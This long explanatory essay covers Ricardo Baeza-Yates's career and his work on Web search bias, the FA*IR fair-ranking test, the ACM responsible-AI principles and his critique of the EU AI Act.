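# Ricardo Baeza-Yates on algorithmic bias and responsible AI governance

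## Career, advisory posts and basic terms

Ricardo Baeza-Yates is a Chilean-Spanish computer scientist. He spent the first decades of his career working on text-search algorithms, Web search engines, and the records people leave when they use them. In 2016 he began to lecture on the biases in those records. Much of his work since then concerns what he calls responsible AI, meaning AI for which the institutions that make and operate it are accountable, including for its legality, ethics and effects.

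One argument connects algorithmic bias to responsible AI governance. People have biases, and so do the data they produce. A model built from those data inherits the biases and may add to them. A machine cannot be held accountable, so the institution that builds or runs it must be. *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, Baeza-Yates's slides for a 2026 summer school in Vienna, groups the problems under the three headings in its title, where "ML" is machine learning and "us" includes people's cognitive biases and incompetence. He wrote there that data are only a proxy for reality, and therefore machine learning does not always work. On who answers for the failures, he said in Zicari's *On Responsible AI. Interview with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (2022) that part of the job is to identify "the humans with real executive power" before a system goes wrong.

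### Search and machine learning in one query

Information retrieval is the field that deals with finding the documents in a very large collection that meet a person's need. When someone types "santiago weather" into a search engine, far more pages contain the two words than anyone could read, so the order of the results matters more than the full set. Ranking is the step that puts them in order.

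The words of a query alone don't determine how a search engine should rank its results. Someone searching for the weather in Santiago may mean the city in Chile, the one in Cuba or Santiago de Compostela in Spain, and may want tonight's temperature or the best month for a holiday. Baeza-Yates described one approach in a profile by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), when he worked at the search company NTENT. He said the main goal there was to predict the intention behind a query, so the engine ranks the tasks the person might have in mind and then ranks the answers within each task.

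Such predictions come from machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples, called training data, rather than writing the ranking rule by hand. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The adjusted program is called the model.

Search companies have a cheap supply of examples in click data, the log of what each person asked, which results the engine showed, and which one the person chose. If most people who type "santiago weather" click on a forecast for Chile, a model trained on the log will put the Chilean forecast higher next time. Often that is right. But people also click on a result because it is first, and Baeza-Yates traces his interest in bias to this fact in an interview with a former doctoral student, Graells-Garrido, in *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*. Suppose the Chilean forecast began at the top by accident. It collects clicks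 there, the clicks go into the training data, and the next model has apparent evidence that the forecast belonged at the top all along. The person in Cuba has to scroll. (His 2018 article "Bias on the Web" follows this loop through all its stages.)

Baeza-Yates then moved from clicks to demographic differences, such as how searches differ between men and women or between Europeans and South Americans. He told Graells-Garrido that changing such biases takes affirmative action, and gave his own supervision as an example, since half of the 32 doctoral students he had graduated were women.

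A search engine retrieves pages that people wrote, while the large language model (LLM) behind a chatbot, trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text, produces a probable answer that may be false, for example about the weather in Santiago. Northeastern University quotes Baeza-Yates as saying it is a mistake to rely on such a system for facts "when it is really making predictions not searching". Engineers can combine search with an LLM by having the model write its answer from retrieved documents. He thinks this works well in narrow settings but can go wrong in open ones.

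To explain the danger, he borrows the linguist Emily Bender's argument that a search engine that is wrong 1% of the time is worse than one that is wrong half the time, because people will trust the first completely and never notice its errors. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since someone who asks the better engine a hundred questions gets one wrong answer instead of fifty. The argument is convincing when the user cannot check the answer and a single error can do serious harm, as in health, the application he warns about.

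### From string matching to the Institute for Experiential AI

Baeza-Yates studied computing and electrical engineering at the Universidad de Chile. According to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*, he received his doctorate from the University of Waterloo in Canada in May 1989, working under Gaston Gonnet on the New Oxford English Dictionary project. His thesis contains an algorithm that is still named after both men.

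A program can find the word "santiago" in a long text by tracking eight possibilities at once: the last letter it read matches the first letter of the word, the last two match the first two, and so on up to a full match. Computer scientists call this a non-deterministic automaton. It is small, but slow to run one possibility at a time. Converting it into a deterministic automaton, which is in only one state at any moment, makes it fast, but the number of states can grow exponentially for complicated patterns. Baeza-Yates and Gonnet saw that each possibility needs only one bit, since it is either active or not. All eight bits fit into one unit of computer memory, and the machine updates them together for each new letter with one shift and one logical OR, which is why the algorithm is also called "shift-or". A standard computer could handle words of 32 or 64 letters this way. Researchers later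 extended the method to searches that tolerate spelling errors and to computational biology.

He returned to Chile in 1989, when by his own account only a handful of people there had doctorates in the field. At 34 he became the youngest full professor in the history of the Universidad de Chile. He directed its Center for Web Research until 2005. He also helped build TodoCL, a search engine for the whole Chilean Web that used clustering (the automatic grouping of similar items) to suggest further queries. He and Berthier Ribeiro-Neto wrote the textbook *Modern Information Retrieval*, published in 1999, with a second edition in 2011, according to KTH's *Ricardo Alberto Baeza-Yates*.

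Yahoo hired him in January 2006 to open its research laboratory in Barcelona, where he already held a chair at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra. He stayed until February 2016, later in California, and as a vice president of research he led teams of up to 150 people. He now advises governments on AI, and dates his first use of it to 2006. From 2016 to 2020 he was chief technology officer of NTENT.

From January 2021 to March 2025 he was director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, on its Silicon Valley campus. In the interview with Zicari, he said the institute offered companies help with AI ethics strategy, risk analysis and training, along with an on-demand ethics board, algorithm audits and a registry of AI systems. In his view, a full audit covers a system's effects on its users as well as the technical part. For the search engine above, auditors would examine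 the click log and the ranking model, and then check whether people in Cuba get worse answers than people in Chile.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this worked. Baeza-Yates cited confidentiality and gave Zicari no details of particular projects, so the interview provides no evidence of what the institute's board or audits changed, though it is good evidence of what the institute offered.

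### Barcelona and the present posts

On 27 May 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center named him director of its new AI Institute, with the task of bringing together more than 320 AI researchers from across the centre (BSC, 2025). Three months later the centre announced that he would leave on 31 August, by agreement, because of "unfulfilled mutual expectations" (AIwire, *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director*, 2025). It did not explain what either side had expected. His starting date is uncertain. The centre wrote that he had directed the institute since May, but Graells-Garrido, introducing the interview that year, expected him to take up the post in September.

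In September 2025 he became a part-time professor at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, under WASP, a Swedish research programme in AI and autonomous systems. His slides of July 2026 list his affiliations as KTH, Pompeu Fabra, and You.com, a San Francisco search company where he is Search Chief Scientist. The biography in TU Wien's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates* also lists the You.com post, along with a part-time chair at the Universidad de Chile and several affiliated and visiting positions.

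On 3 September 2026 the Santiago newspaper *El Mercurio* ran an interview with Baeza-Yates, available as GDA's *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*, and introduced him as a professor at the Universidad de Chile and chief scientific officer of Theodora AI. The newspaper did not mention You.com or KTH, which is weak evidence that he had left either. Theodora makes tools that detect, measure and correct bias in an organisation's communications and algorithms, according to IRCAI (2025), a research centre that lists AI projects with social aims. Baeza-Yates therefore has a commercial as well as a scholarly interest in detecting bias, which is relevant when he recommends it to others.

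He also continues to publish on the subject. KTH's *Publications by Ricardo Alberto Baeza-Yates* includes a 2025 conference paper on reducing bias in data and a 2026 one on credit scoring. The second concerns "reject inference", in which lenders estimate how the applicants they turned down would have repaid. This is the same problem as with clicks, because the lender has repayment records only for the people it accepted.

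In 2024 Chile gave Baeza-Yates its National Prize for Applied and Technological Sciences. Martínez and Gutiérrez write in *Mi utopía es que si la IA hace todos los trabajos*, a university magazine interview, that he was the first computer scientist to receive it. Baeza-Yates took the prize as a sign that Chile now accepts computing as a mature science.

### Advisory roles

Baeza-Yates is listed on many committees, and readers can easily mistake membership of a committee for authorship of its publications. The best-documented case is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fifteen founding members set up in 2020 to support joint work on AI governance. The first member list of its working group on responsible AI, in GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), does not include him. The *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021)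 lists him as one of 11 observers, a separate category from the group's 35 experts. He was not on the committee for either of the group's two main projects that year, a climate roadmap for governments and a proposal for studying how social media recommendations affect users. The *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) still lists him as an observer.

By November 2024 he had become a full expert of the group. In *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions*, Howson (2024) thanked him and three others for supporting a project "in its different phases". The project paired mentors with 21 teams from eleven countries, including 13 teams in an African track, that wanted to expand their AI applications without lowering their standards. An application that treats its first users fairly may, for instance, amplify bias once it has more users and they are more varied. Howson, a consultant, prepared the report,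 and three other people led the project. She does not name Baeza-Yates among the mentors, and her acknowledgement does not specify how he supported the project. GPAI had planned the report before merging with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in mid-2024. According to the OECD's page *Working Group on Responsible AI*, members of the two bodies did not have to approve the report, so it does not carry the authority of governments.

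He sat on the Spanish government's AI Council from 2019 to 2023, according to his CV. BSC confirms his membership and says the council drafted the current national AI strategy, but does not attribute any part of the text to him. Any influence he has had on policy in Chile has come from outside the government. His CV lists no official advisory post there, though in interviews he has urged the country not to copy the European Union's AI law. In his policy work for ACM, by contrast, he helped write the text.

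Baeza-Yates says in *Ricardo Baeza-Yates' Personal Web Site* that he is one of the experts involved in fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's responsible AI initiative for Latin America and the Caribbean. He also says he co-founded OptIA, a Chilean non-governmental organisation for algorithmic transparency and inclusion. The biography below Zicari's interview repeats both statements in almost the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. Neither text gives dates or names anything he wrote for the two bodies.

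## How bias enters the Web and how a ranking can be corrected

The Chilean forecast stays at the top of the weather results because it started there. This is one example of a pattern that Baeza-Yates described in "Bias on the Web", a June 2018 article in the ACM's magazine. He distinguishes statistical bias, a systematic deviation caused by a faulty estimate or sample, from cultural bias, which comes from shared beliefs, and cognitive bias, which affects how people judge and decide.

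Baeza-Yates then arranges more specific biases in a cycle. A small share of users produces most of the content, which he calls activity bias, and some groups hardly contribute at all. He cites an estimate that more than half of the most popular websites are in English, the native language of about 5% of the world's people. An algorithm learns from this content and from records of how people use it, and may add a distortion of its own. People can click only on what they are shown (presentation bias), and they click more on what is placed first (position bias). They also prefer answers that agree with what they already believe. Their clicks and the new pages they create become input to the Web again, and the resulting bias is called second-order bias.

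### What counts as algorithmic bias

Baeza-Yates reserves the term "algorithmic bias" for bias that the algorithm itself adds to what is in its input data. If a model learns word meanings from US news and then pairs "she" with "nurse" and "he" with "surgeon", this is mainly data bias in his terms, because the model picked up what journalists had written, though many people would call it algorithmic bias.

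The wider use is common. The philosopher Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, applies the phrase to bias anywhere in a computational system. But she also defends the idea behind the narrow use, against AI researchers such as Yann LeCun who trace the problem to the data. In one of her examples, which involves no machine learning, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then hired teachers too slowly. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Correcting the data would not have helped, because the names were already right.

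The narrow definition helps an engineer find the fault. It matters little to someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan, and a company could use it to call its algorithm unbiased even when the output harms people.

Baeza-Yates gives a photo site as an extreme example. A user uploads a picture of a beach and types two tags. The site suggests five more that people gave to similar photos, and she clicks on three of them. This is quicker than thinking of words, so next time she types fewer tags of her own. But the recommender needs tags that people invent. As they invent fewer, it has less to learn from, and eventually it mostly repeats its old suggestions. *Web Science and Biases in Big Data* (Bruns, 2016) reports Baeza-Yates's claim in a conference keynote that the algorithm will kill the "folksonomy", the vocabulary that users build by tagging freely.

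The example doesn't fit his definition well, because each suggestion may reflect the existing tags accurately. The damage comes later, when the suggestions return as data, which is second-order bias. How fast new tags run out also depends on who does the tagging. Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Wisdom of the Few?*, studied "supertaggers", the small minority who create most of the tags. If supertaggers ignore the suggestions, new tags will keep appearing.

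### How few people write the content

Baeza-Yates has himself measured activity bias, which is part of the cycle. In *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015) calculated what share of a site's active users produced half of its content. On Facebook it was 7%, based on wall posts from the New Orleans network from 2006 to 2008. On Twitter it was 2.4% of the 12 million people who posted between March and May 2009. On Amazon, 4% of the almost 900,000 people who reviewed films between 1997 and 2012 wrote half of the reviews.

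For Wikipedia, they used a published finding that 2,005 people had created half of the almost 4.5 million articles in English. These people were just under 0.01% of the 20.8 million registered editors. "Bias on the Web" gives 0.04% for this group, but in the original study that percentage refers to the 10,000 busiest editors, who made a third of all edits. "Bias on the Web" also misdates the Twitter data to 2011.

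These percentages are hard to compare because Wikipedia's is a share of everyone who ever registered, while the others are shares of only the people who posted. Counting all 42 million Twitter users would lower Twitter's figure to 0.7%. The length of the period also matters. Half of the tweets came from 5.8% of active Twitter users over one week, but from 2.4% over three months. The top group grew only from about 232,000 people to 294,000, as a longer period mostly adds people who post once or twice.

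In 2018 Baeza-Yates concluded that the Web gives only an illusion of the wisdom of the crowd, the idea that many independent judgements together beat those of a few experts. Some of the evidence supports him. The heaviest Twitter users were largely the same people from week to week, and links among them were about 29 times as dense as among the other active users, so their judgements were probably not independent.

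But a few people can write a large share of a site's reviews without dominating the score of any one film. Someone who reviews a thousand films normally counts once in each film's average, so each score may still reflect many people. The concentration matters more for a language model trained on all the reviews together, because half of them come from 4% of the writers.

The Wikipedia count is also limited because it covers only who wrote the first version of an article, and later editors may have replaced every sentence. The share credited to a small group also depends on how contribution is measured. *The elites and bourgeoisie* recounts how Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales reported that 2.5% of logged-in users made half of all logged-in edits, while Kittur and colleagues used a different measure and found that the many small contributors counted for more.

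Baeza-Yates accepts that content concentrated among a few contributors is not necessarily low in quality. He calls this bias positive in Wikipedia's case, because the early authors probably set off the encyclopedia's growth. On Amazon, 64% of the reviews had been found helpful by at least one reader, and two thirds of the reviewers had written at least one such review. Half of the helpful reviews came from 2.5% of users, mainly because those people wrote so much. He also suspected that paid fake reviews explained part of this concentration. Amazon sued almost 1,000 people over such reviews.

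All the data date from 2014 or earlier, and Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper already called their datasets "a bit old" in 2015. The percentages shouldn't be quoted as facts about today's platforms.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a blogger writing about winter in Santiago searches the Web, opens a few of the top results and quotes them in the post she publishes. The search engine records her clicks as evidence that those pages were good. When it next crawls the Web, it also finds her post, which repeats their content. The top pages now have more clicks and more copies, while a better page in fortieth place has gained neither, and the next blogger starts from this ranking.

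In 2008 Baeza-Yates and two colleagues found that about 35% of the content on the Chilean Web was duplicated, and they could trace which pages derived from which others. "Bias on the Web" also cites an estimate that copies and near-copies made up about 20% of static Web content in 2003. These figures are consistent with the loop, but they do not show how much of the copying the ranking caused. People also copy press releases and mirror whole sites, and spammers copy good pages. Measuring the ranking's effect would require knowing which sources the writers found through a search engine.

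The usual remedy for presentation bias is "explore and exploit". The engine explores by randomly mixing some untested pages into the top results for part of its traffic. If people choose one of these pages, the engine has evidence of its value and can exploit that evidence by ranking the page higher for everyone.

When a search engine explores by ranking untested pages first, some users get worse results. If the usual top page satisfies 60 of every 100 people and a typical untested page satisfies 40, putting an untested page first in five of every 100 searches leaves one more person in a hundred dissatisfied. The company may also lose advertising income. In slides for a talk, Baeza-Yates (2017) asks how much exploration presentation bias requires. There is no general answer, because it depends on how quickly new pages appear and how much harm a bad result does. Engineers can also give less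 weight to clicks on highly ranked results, which has smaller drawbacks but does nothing for pages that nobody has seen.

### More data or the right data

Simply collecting more clicks would not break the loop, because even a log of a billion searches contains no clicks on pages the engine never showed. More records reduce random error, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, but they do not reduce systematic error.

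Baeza-Yates titled a 2013 workshop paper "Big Data or Right Data?". In a later version of the argument, *BIG, small or Right Data* (Baeza-Yates, 2018), he tells organisations to ask which data a problem needs, how much of it, and what they can do with the data they have. He notes that most companies will never have big data.

Baeza-Yates gives health and learning conditions as a case where more data does not help. Records are scarce because the conditions are infrequent and people keep them private, and symptoms vary a great deal from person to person. A program trained on thousands of other children may misjudge a particular child, so the best training data is that child's own. Baeza-Yates calls generalisation impossible here, which is too strong, since other children's records can still provide a first estimate for the program to adjust as the child's own data comes in.

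A larger dataset does help with some questions. *Big*, part of a text on research with large datasets, lists estimates for subgroups, rare events and small differences among them. Rare conditions are therefore an awkward case for Baeza-Yates, because a researcher may need a very large dataset to find enough examples. In *Big Data or Small Data?*, Baeza-Yates (2017) accepts that some improvements come simply from more data.

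In the same article he describes an experiment in which 29 teams of analysts tested one hypothesis on one dataset. Twenty found support for it and nine did not. He suggests that the main source of bias may be how people use data, rather than the data themselves. The experiment shows that analysts' choices matter, but because every team had the same data, it cannot show that those choices matter more than the data.

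### FA\*IR, a test for ranked lists

Exploration gives unknown pages a chance, but when the results are people, such as job candidates, an operator may want a firmer guarantee. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), a paper that Baeza-Yates co-wrote, provides one for a single protected group, meaning a group that a fairness rule should keep from being disadvantaged.

The operator chooses the group and a target share, p, which comes from a law or a voluntary commitment. In larger Spanish voting districts, for example, at least 40% of political candidates must be women. The method assumes the operator already knows that the original ranking is unfair, and does not itself detect discrimination.

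The test compares the list with a series of coin tosses. Imagine a coin that comes up "protected" with probability p. After each toss, someone adds the best remaining candidate from the group that came up. Zehlike and colleagues treat a list made this way as fair. A real list fails if it has so few protected candidates that the coin would produce that few, or fewer, with a probability of at most α, the significance level. For x protected candidates in the first i places, the list passes if

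$$F(x;i,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{i}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{i-j}>\alpha .$$

The list has to pass at every prefix, that is, for the first place, the first two, the first three and so on, because recruiters stop reading at different points. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the minimum numbers for ten places are:

| Places read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected candidates required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

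If a fair coin toss decides whether each place in a list goes to a protected candidate, the chance that the first three places include none is 1/8, or 12.5%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the list may begin with three unprotected people. For four places the chance falls to 6.25%, so the list needs at least one protected candidate among its first four people.

To build a list that passes, the algorithm sorts the candidates into two queues, protected and unprotected, each in order of score. At each place it checks whether the list would fall below the minimum without another protected candidate. If so, it takes the first candidate from the protected queue. Otherwise it takes the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of the queues.

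In January 2017 a search for copywriters on XING, a careers site used mainly in German-speaking countries, returned six men, then a woman, then three more men. If that order reflected the scores, FA\*IR with the settings above would move the woman up to fourth and bring the next two women into the list at seventh and ninth.

Each test on its own wrongly rejects at most 10% of fair lists, but a fair list must pass ten tests, so the combined rate can be higher. If each place is filled by the toss of a fair coin, the first nine places have 512 equally likely outcomes. The list first fails at place four in 32 of them, at place seven in 16 and at place nine in 18. Place ten adds no new requirement, so the ten tests together reject a fair list in 66 of 512 cases, about 12.9%. The excess over 10% generally grows with longer lists.

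Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the α of the individual tests until the whole procedure rejects 10% of fair lists. For 1,000 places and p = 0.5, the adjusted α is 0.0096. In short lists, the minimums change by whole people, so there may be no α that gives exactly 10%. With ten places, the procedure rejects 11.1% of fair lists at an α of 0.08 and 7.5% at 0.06.

They tried the method on criminal-risk scores from the US system COMPAS, German credit ratings, results of the SAT (a US college admission test) and the XING profiles. Some of the results:

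| Ranking | Protected group | Share by score alone | Share with FA\*IR | Places lost by the worst-treated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1,000 lowest-risk people | African Americans | 25% | 46% (p = 0.5) | 319 |
| German credit, top 100 | Under 35 | 24% | 50% (p = 0.6) | 30 |
| German credit, top 100 | Under 25 | 9% | 15% (p = 0.2) | 7 |
| SAT, top 1,500 | Women | 49% | 57% (p = 0.6) | 365 |

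The shares can end up below p because the test allows any shortfall that could be due to chance. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is the order by score alone, every FA\*IR list scored at least 0.98. The comparison method, by Feldman and colleagues, raises the protected group's scores until their distribution matches the other group's. FA\*IR generally did as well or better, but on the SAT data the Feldman method excluded better-qualified people to a lesser degree.

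Although the average is near 1, one person dropped 319 places. Zehlike and colleagues designed their measures to keep such losses visible, which is a strength of their approach. Whether a drop is unfair also depends on whether the original scores were right. If COMPAS overstates the risk that African Americans will reoffend, as its critics argue, then some of the people who dropped had been ranked too high before.

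### The first three places

With p = 0.5, an employer who interviews only the top three could see three men every time, even if every list passed the test. Lower targets allow a longer run of places with no one from the protected group. US federal agencies have a goal of 12% for workers with disabilities, and at that target, even with the unadjusted α of 0.1, the first 18 places can all go to people without disabilities.

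Position bias makes this worse. Zehlike and colleagues measure ranking quality with weights that fall logarithmically down the list. If readers' attention follows the same weights, the top three of ten places receive 47% of it. Protected candidates in places four, seven and nine, which only just meets the minimum, would hold 30% of the places but receive 23% of the attention.

In FA\*IR's defence, three places are too few to tell bias from chance. Ferrara (2026) similarly argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that the fairness metrics commonly used in audits often flag differences for small groups that are only noise. He proposes tests that adapt to group size and show the smallest disparity they can detect.

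This defends the test well for a single list, but poorly for a system that answers thousands of searches. The chance that ten fair, unrelated lists would all start with three men is about one in a billion. An auditor who pooled the searches would notice the pattern, but FA\*IR checks each list separately.

Later methods deal with part of the problem, and the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) cites two by members of the FA\*IR team. In 2018 Meike Zehlike and Carlos Castillo proposed reducing differences in exposure, the attention a group receives from its places in the ranking, while the model is still learning. First place counts for more than fourth, so training penalizes a ranking with three men at the top. However, unlike FA\*IR, a model trained this way does not guarantee a minimum for a group in any particular list.

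The other method, from a 2022 paper that Baeza-Yates also co-authored, extends fair ranking to several protected groups, which the 2017 paper had left for future work. An operator could set targets for women and for people with disabilities in the same list. Women with disabilities are a smaller group than either, which makes it harder for any statistical test to distinguish exclusion from chance.

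## What responsible AI requires of institutions and of the law

Before anyone can run FA\*IR, someone has to choose the protected group and the target share, and decide that a computer should rank the candidates at all. Baeza-Yates wants institutions to answer for such decisions. This is why he uses the term "responsible AI" and rejects the common alternatives "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI".

### Responsible, ethical or trustworthy

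Baeza-Yates objects to the term "ethical AI" because a machine is not a moral agent, so the adjective credits software with a human trait. His main objection to "trustworthy AI", which he made in *Unpacking Responsible AI with Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, a 2023 data.world podcast, is that AI systems sometimes fail, and asking people to trust them leaves the risk with the user instead of the builder.

Baeza-Yates asked the podcast's hosts to imagine a lift with a sign saying that it works 99% of the time. Neither would take it. He would get in if the sign said instead that the lift fails 1% of the time and stops when it does. The failure rate is the same, but he now knows what happens when the lift fails. This is a good argument for judging systems by their errors rather than their accuracy, as he also recommended to Zicari. It is a weaker argument against the word "trustworthy", because people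 have reason to trust a lift that fails safely.

He also thinks trust is nearly all-or-nothing, since nobody says they trust a person 50%. But people trust doctors who sometimes get a diagnosis wrong, and they trust a weather forecast for tomorrow more than one for next week.

The European Commission's expert group, whose 2019 guidelines did much to spread the term "trustworthy AI", defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and listed accountability among its requirements. This definition requires developers to earn trust, and Baeza-Yates asks for much the same. In a footnote to the ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) urge designers to produce enough evidence of a system's reliability that people can use it responsibly. In *Responsible AI*, his slides for a talk in Vienna, Baeza-Yates (2023) gives "improve trustworthiness"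 as the goal of transparency.

Other researchers combine the terms. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues propose building responsible AI from trustworthy AI technologies, plus auditing and accountability. In *Unravelling Responsible AI*, a review of earlier reviews, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues note how much "responsible AI" overlaps with "ethical AI". Readers therefore cannot infer much about a company's practice from which of these terms it uses.

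Baeza-Yates admits that responsibility, like ethics and trustworthiness, is a human trait, but he says the law already extends it to institutions. A court can order a company to pay damages even though the company has no conscience. This does not fully separate "responsible" from "ethical" and "trustworthy", since people describe companies with those words too, but responsibility is the one of the three that courts routinely enforce.

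He has kept the term "responsible AI", most prominently in the title of "Responsible AI: An Urgent Mandate", a 2024 article with the computer scientist Usama Fayyad. He told the podcast hosts that companies could even use it in their marketing, like "organic" on food, provided they meant it. But the term lacks the legal standard and inspections that organic labels depend on in many countries.

Baeza-Yates's slogan for the same idea is "humans in charge, computers in the loop". Engineers often describe a safeguard as a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what a system does, but that person may have no power to change the system or switch it off. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Uber settled with her family within two weeks, and prosecutors later charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video. The driver, as the human in the loop,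 was at fault for not watching the road, but she had not chosen the software or decided to test it in traffic. Baeza-Yates wants the people who made those decisions to answer for them.

### The ACM principles of 2022

The October 2022 statement sets out duties based on this general view. ACM (2022) presented it as joint work by its US and Europe technology policy committees. Baeza-Yates and Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, were the lead authors and credited eight others with important contributions. The principles cover algorithmic systems, whether or not they use AI.

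There are nine principles, grouped here by when each matters most:

| When | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Legitimacy and competency | Authority to build the system, expertise in its field, a scientific basis, acceptance by the people it affects |
| Design and operation | Minimizing harm | Routine impact assessments, especially for discrimination |
| Design and operation | Security and privacy | Protection against malicious parties in every phase |
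| Design and operation | Transparency | Records of how developers chose data and models; a confidence level for each output; testing by outsiders |
| Design and operation | Interpretability and explainability | Information about the procedure in general and about each decision |
| Design and operation | Maintainability | A log of tests, changes and errors; retraining when conditions change |
| Design and operation | Limiting environmental impacts | Estimates of carbon emissions, and emissions in proportion to the accuracy needed |
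| After failure or harm | Contestability and auditability | Ways to challenge a decision and seek redress; records that let auditors repeat the result |
| After failure or harm | Accountability and responsibility | The organisation answers for the whole system, even if it cannot explain an output |

The groups overlap. An auditor can repeat a result only if the organisation kept the data and the model from the start, so Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask organisations to consider, throughout a system's life, every principle listed after legitimacy and competency. The accountability principle has the most direct legal consequence, because it rules out the defence that nobody can see inside the model. The statement leaves liability to law and public policy.

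Baeza-Yates said on the podcast that he had pushed for several of the new principles, and that legitimacy and competency should be "principle zero". His Vienna slides support this with a table he dates to 2021, a year before the ACM statement, that already has "Legitimacy & Competency" at the top. The elements of that principle include scientific validity and administrative competence.

The principle of legitimacy and competency would stop some projects before anyone wrote code. Baeza-Yates and Matthews give the example of inferring personality traits from pictures of faces, which has no clear scientific basis, so more data or a fairer model would not fix it. The principle would also stop a team of good programmers from building a diagnostic tool without doctors. Baeza-Yates believes it would have prevented the Dutch tax authority from wrongly pursuing families for childcare-benefit fraud,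 because he suspects that an engineer began the work without asking anyone in charge. If senior officials did approve the plan, a rule requiring authorisation would not have stopped it.

The principle also lacks independent oversight, so the organisation that wants the system decides whether it has the authority and competence to build it. The people affected must widely regard it as legitimate, but the statement does not specify how to measure this.

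On the podcast, Baeza-Yates proposed requiring a human rights assessment for AI products, just as builders of large infrastructure must submit an environmental impact assessment. The office reviewing it would have a deadline. He had earlier suggested to Zicari a procedure, only for systems that may harm someone, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines after three phases of studies with people. But a medicine stays the same after approval, while a company may change its software every week, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new study.

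Baeza-Yates would also forbid terms of service in which a software company disclaims all liability. He suggested a one-day course on responsible AI, with a certificate, so that engineers could not plead ignorance. For hard cases, he recommended a small ethics committee of outsiders, because employees have an interest in the company's revenue. He specifically recommended his own institute's on-demand board, in which he also had an interest.

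### What changed from 2017 to 2023

ACM's US committee had published seven principles in January 2017: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Most have a successor in the 2022 list. That list combines access and redress with auditability under contestability, and Baeza-Yates, in his comparison of the two lists, matches validation and testing with maintainability. Data provenance is no longer a separate principle, though under the transparency principle developers should still document their datasets.

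The clearest additions in 2022 were the principles on legitimacy and competency and on limiting environmental impact. Under the 2017 principles, a system's owner was expected to be aware of bias, explain decisions and allow people to challenge them. Since 2022, the owner has also had to justify building the system.

In June 2023 ACM issued further principles for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Baeza-Yates had a smaller part this time, and ACM lists him among the people who assisted, not as a lead author. His slides for a Washington workshop, *Responsible AI & AI Governance* (Baeza-Yates, 2026), name the four additions: limits and guidance on deployment and use, ownership, personal data control, and correctability. Ownership concerns intellectual property, which matters because these models learn from other people's work. Correctability matters because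 a chatbot can repeat a false statement about someone to thousands of users, and removing one web page does not remove the statement from the model.

### The EU AI Act and the regulation of a technology

Baeza-Yates does not expect companies to adopt these principles unprompted, and he and Matthews wrote that market forces are unlikely to make them do so. But he disagrees with how the European Union has legislated. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from some others, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated.

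The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

He first stated his objections when the Act was a draft. One is that lawmakers should regulate problems and sectors, not a technology. Rules for food and health apply whatever technology a company uses. He told Zicari that if Europe writes a law for AI, it will soon need others for distributed ledgers (the technology behind cryptocurrencies) and quantum computing. Complexity Science Hub's *AI*, an account of a 2023 talk in Vienna, quotes him as saying that this would be the first time "we would regulate the use of technology".

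That last claim is wrong, because governments have long had special laws for nuclear power, aircraft and genetically modified crops. The Act is also closer to his proposal than he suggests. Most of its high-risk list covers areas of use, including education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The Act imposes almost no duties for a model that sorts holiday photos but many for a similar model that sorts job applicants.

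His objection is a better fit for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They regulate the technology itself, whatever people use it for. Defenders of these rules usually argue that one flawed model can affect thousands of products in every sector, and that the hospital or school using it has no means of correcting it.

Zicari raised a different defence, that AI poses its own difficulty because people often cannot explain its output. Baeza-Yates agreed that nobody should rely on an unexplained system for critical decisions, and in response he proposed approval in phases. Existing regulators could handle this by sector, with health regulators approving diagnostic tools and financial regulators approving credit models. They would know their field, as the legitimacy principle requires, but each would also need its own AI specialists, and a product that fits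 no sector might have no regulator.

### Four categories for a continuous risk

Baeza-Yates also objects to the Act's division of risk into four categories. He says that risk is a continuous variable and that the categories "do not really exist". He asked his Vienna audience why there is a "high" category but no "medium" one, and compared the division to imposing racial categories on the continuous range of skin colours.

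He is right that the boundaries are partly arbitrary, but the law often needs such boundaries. The risk of a crash rises gradually with the alcohol in a driver's blood, yet the police need a number at which driving becomes an offence. Judging each case separately is slower and makes it hard for anyone to know the rules in advance.

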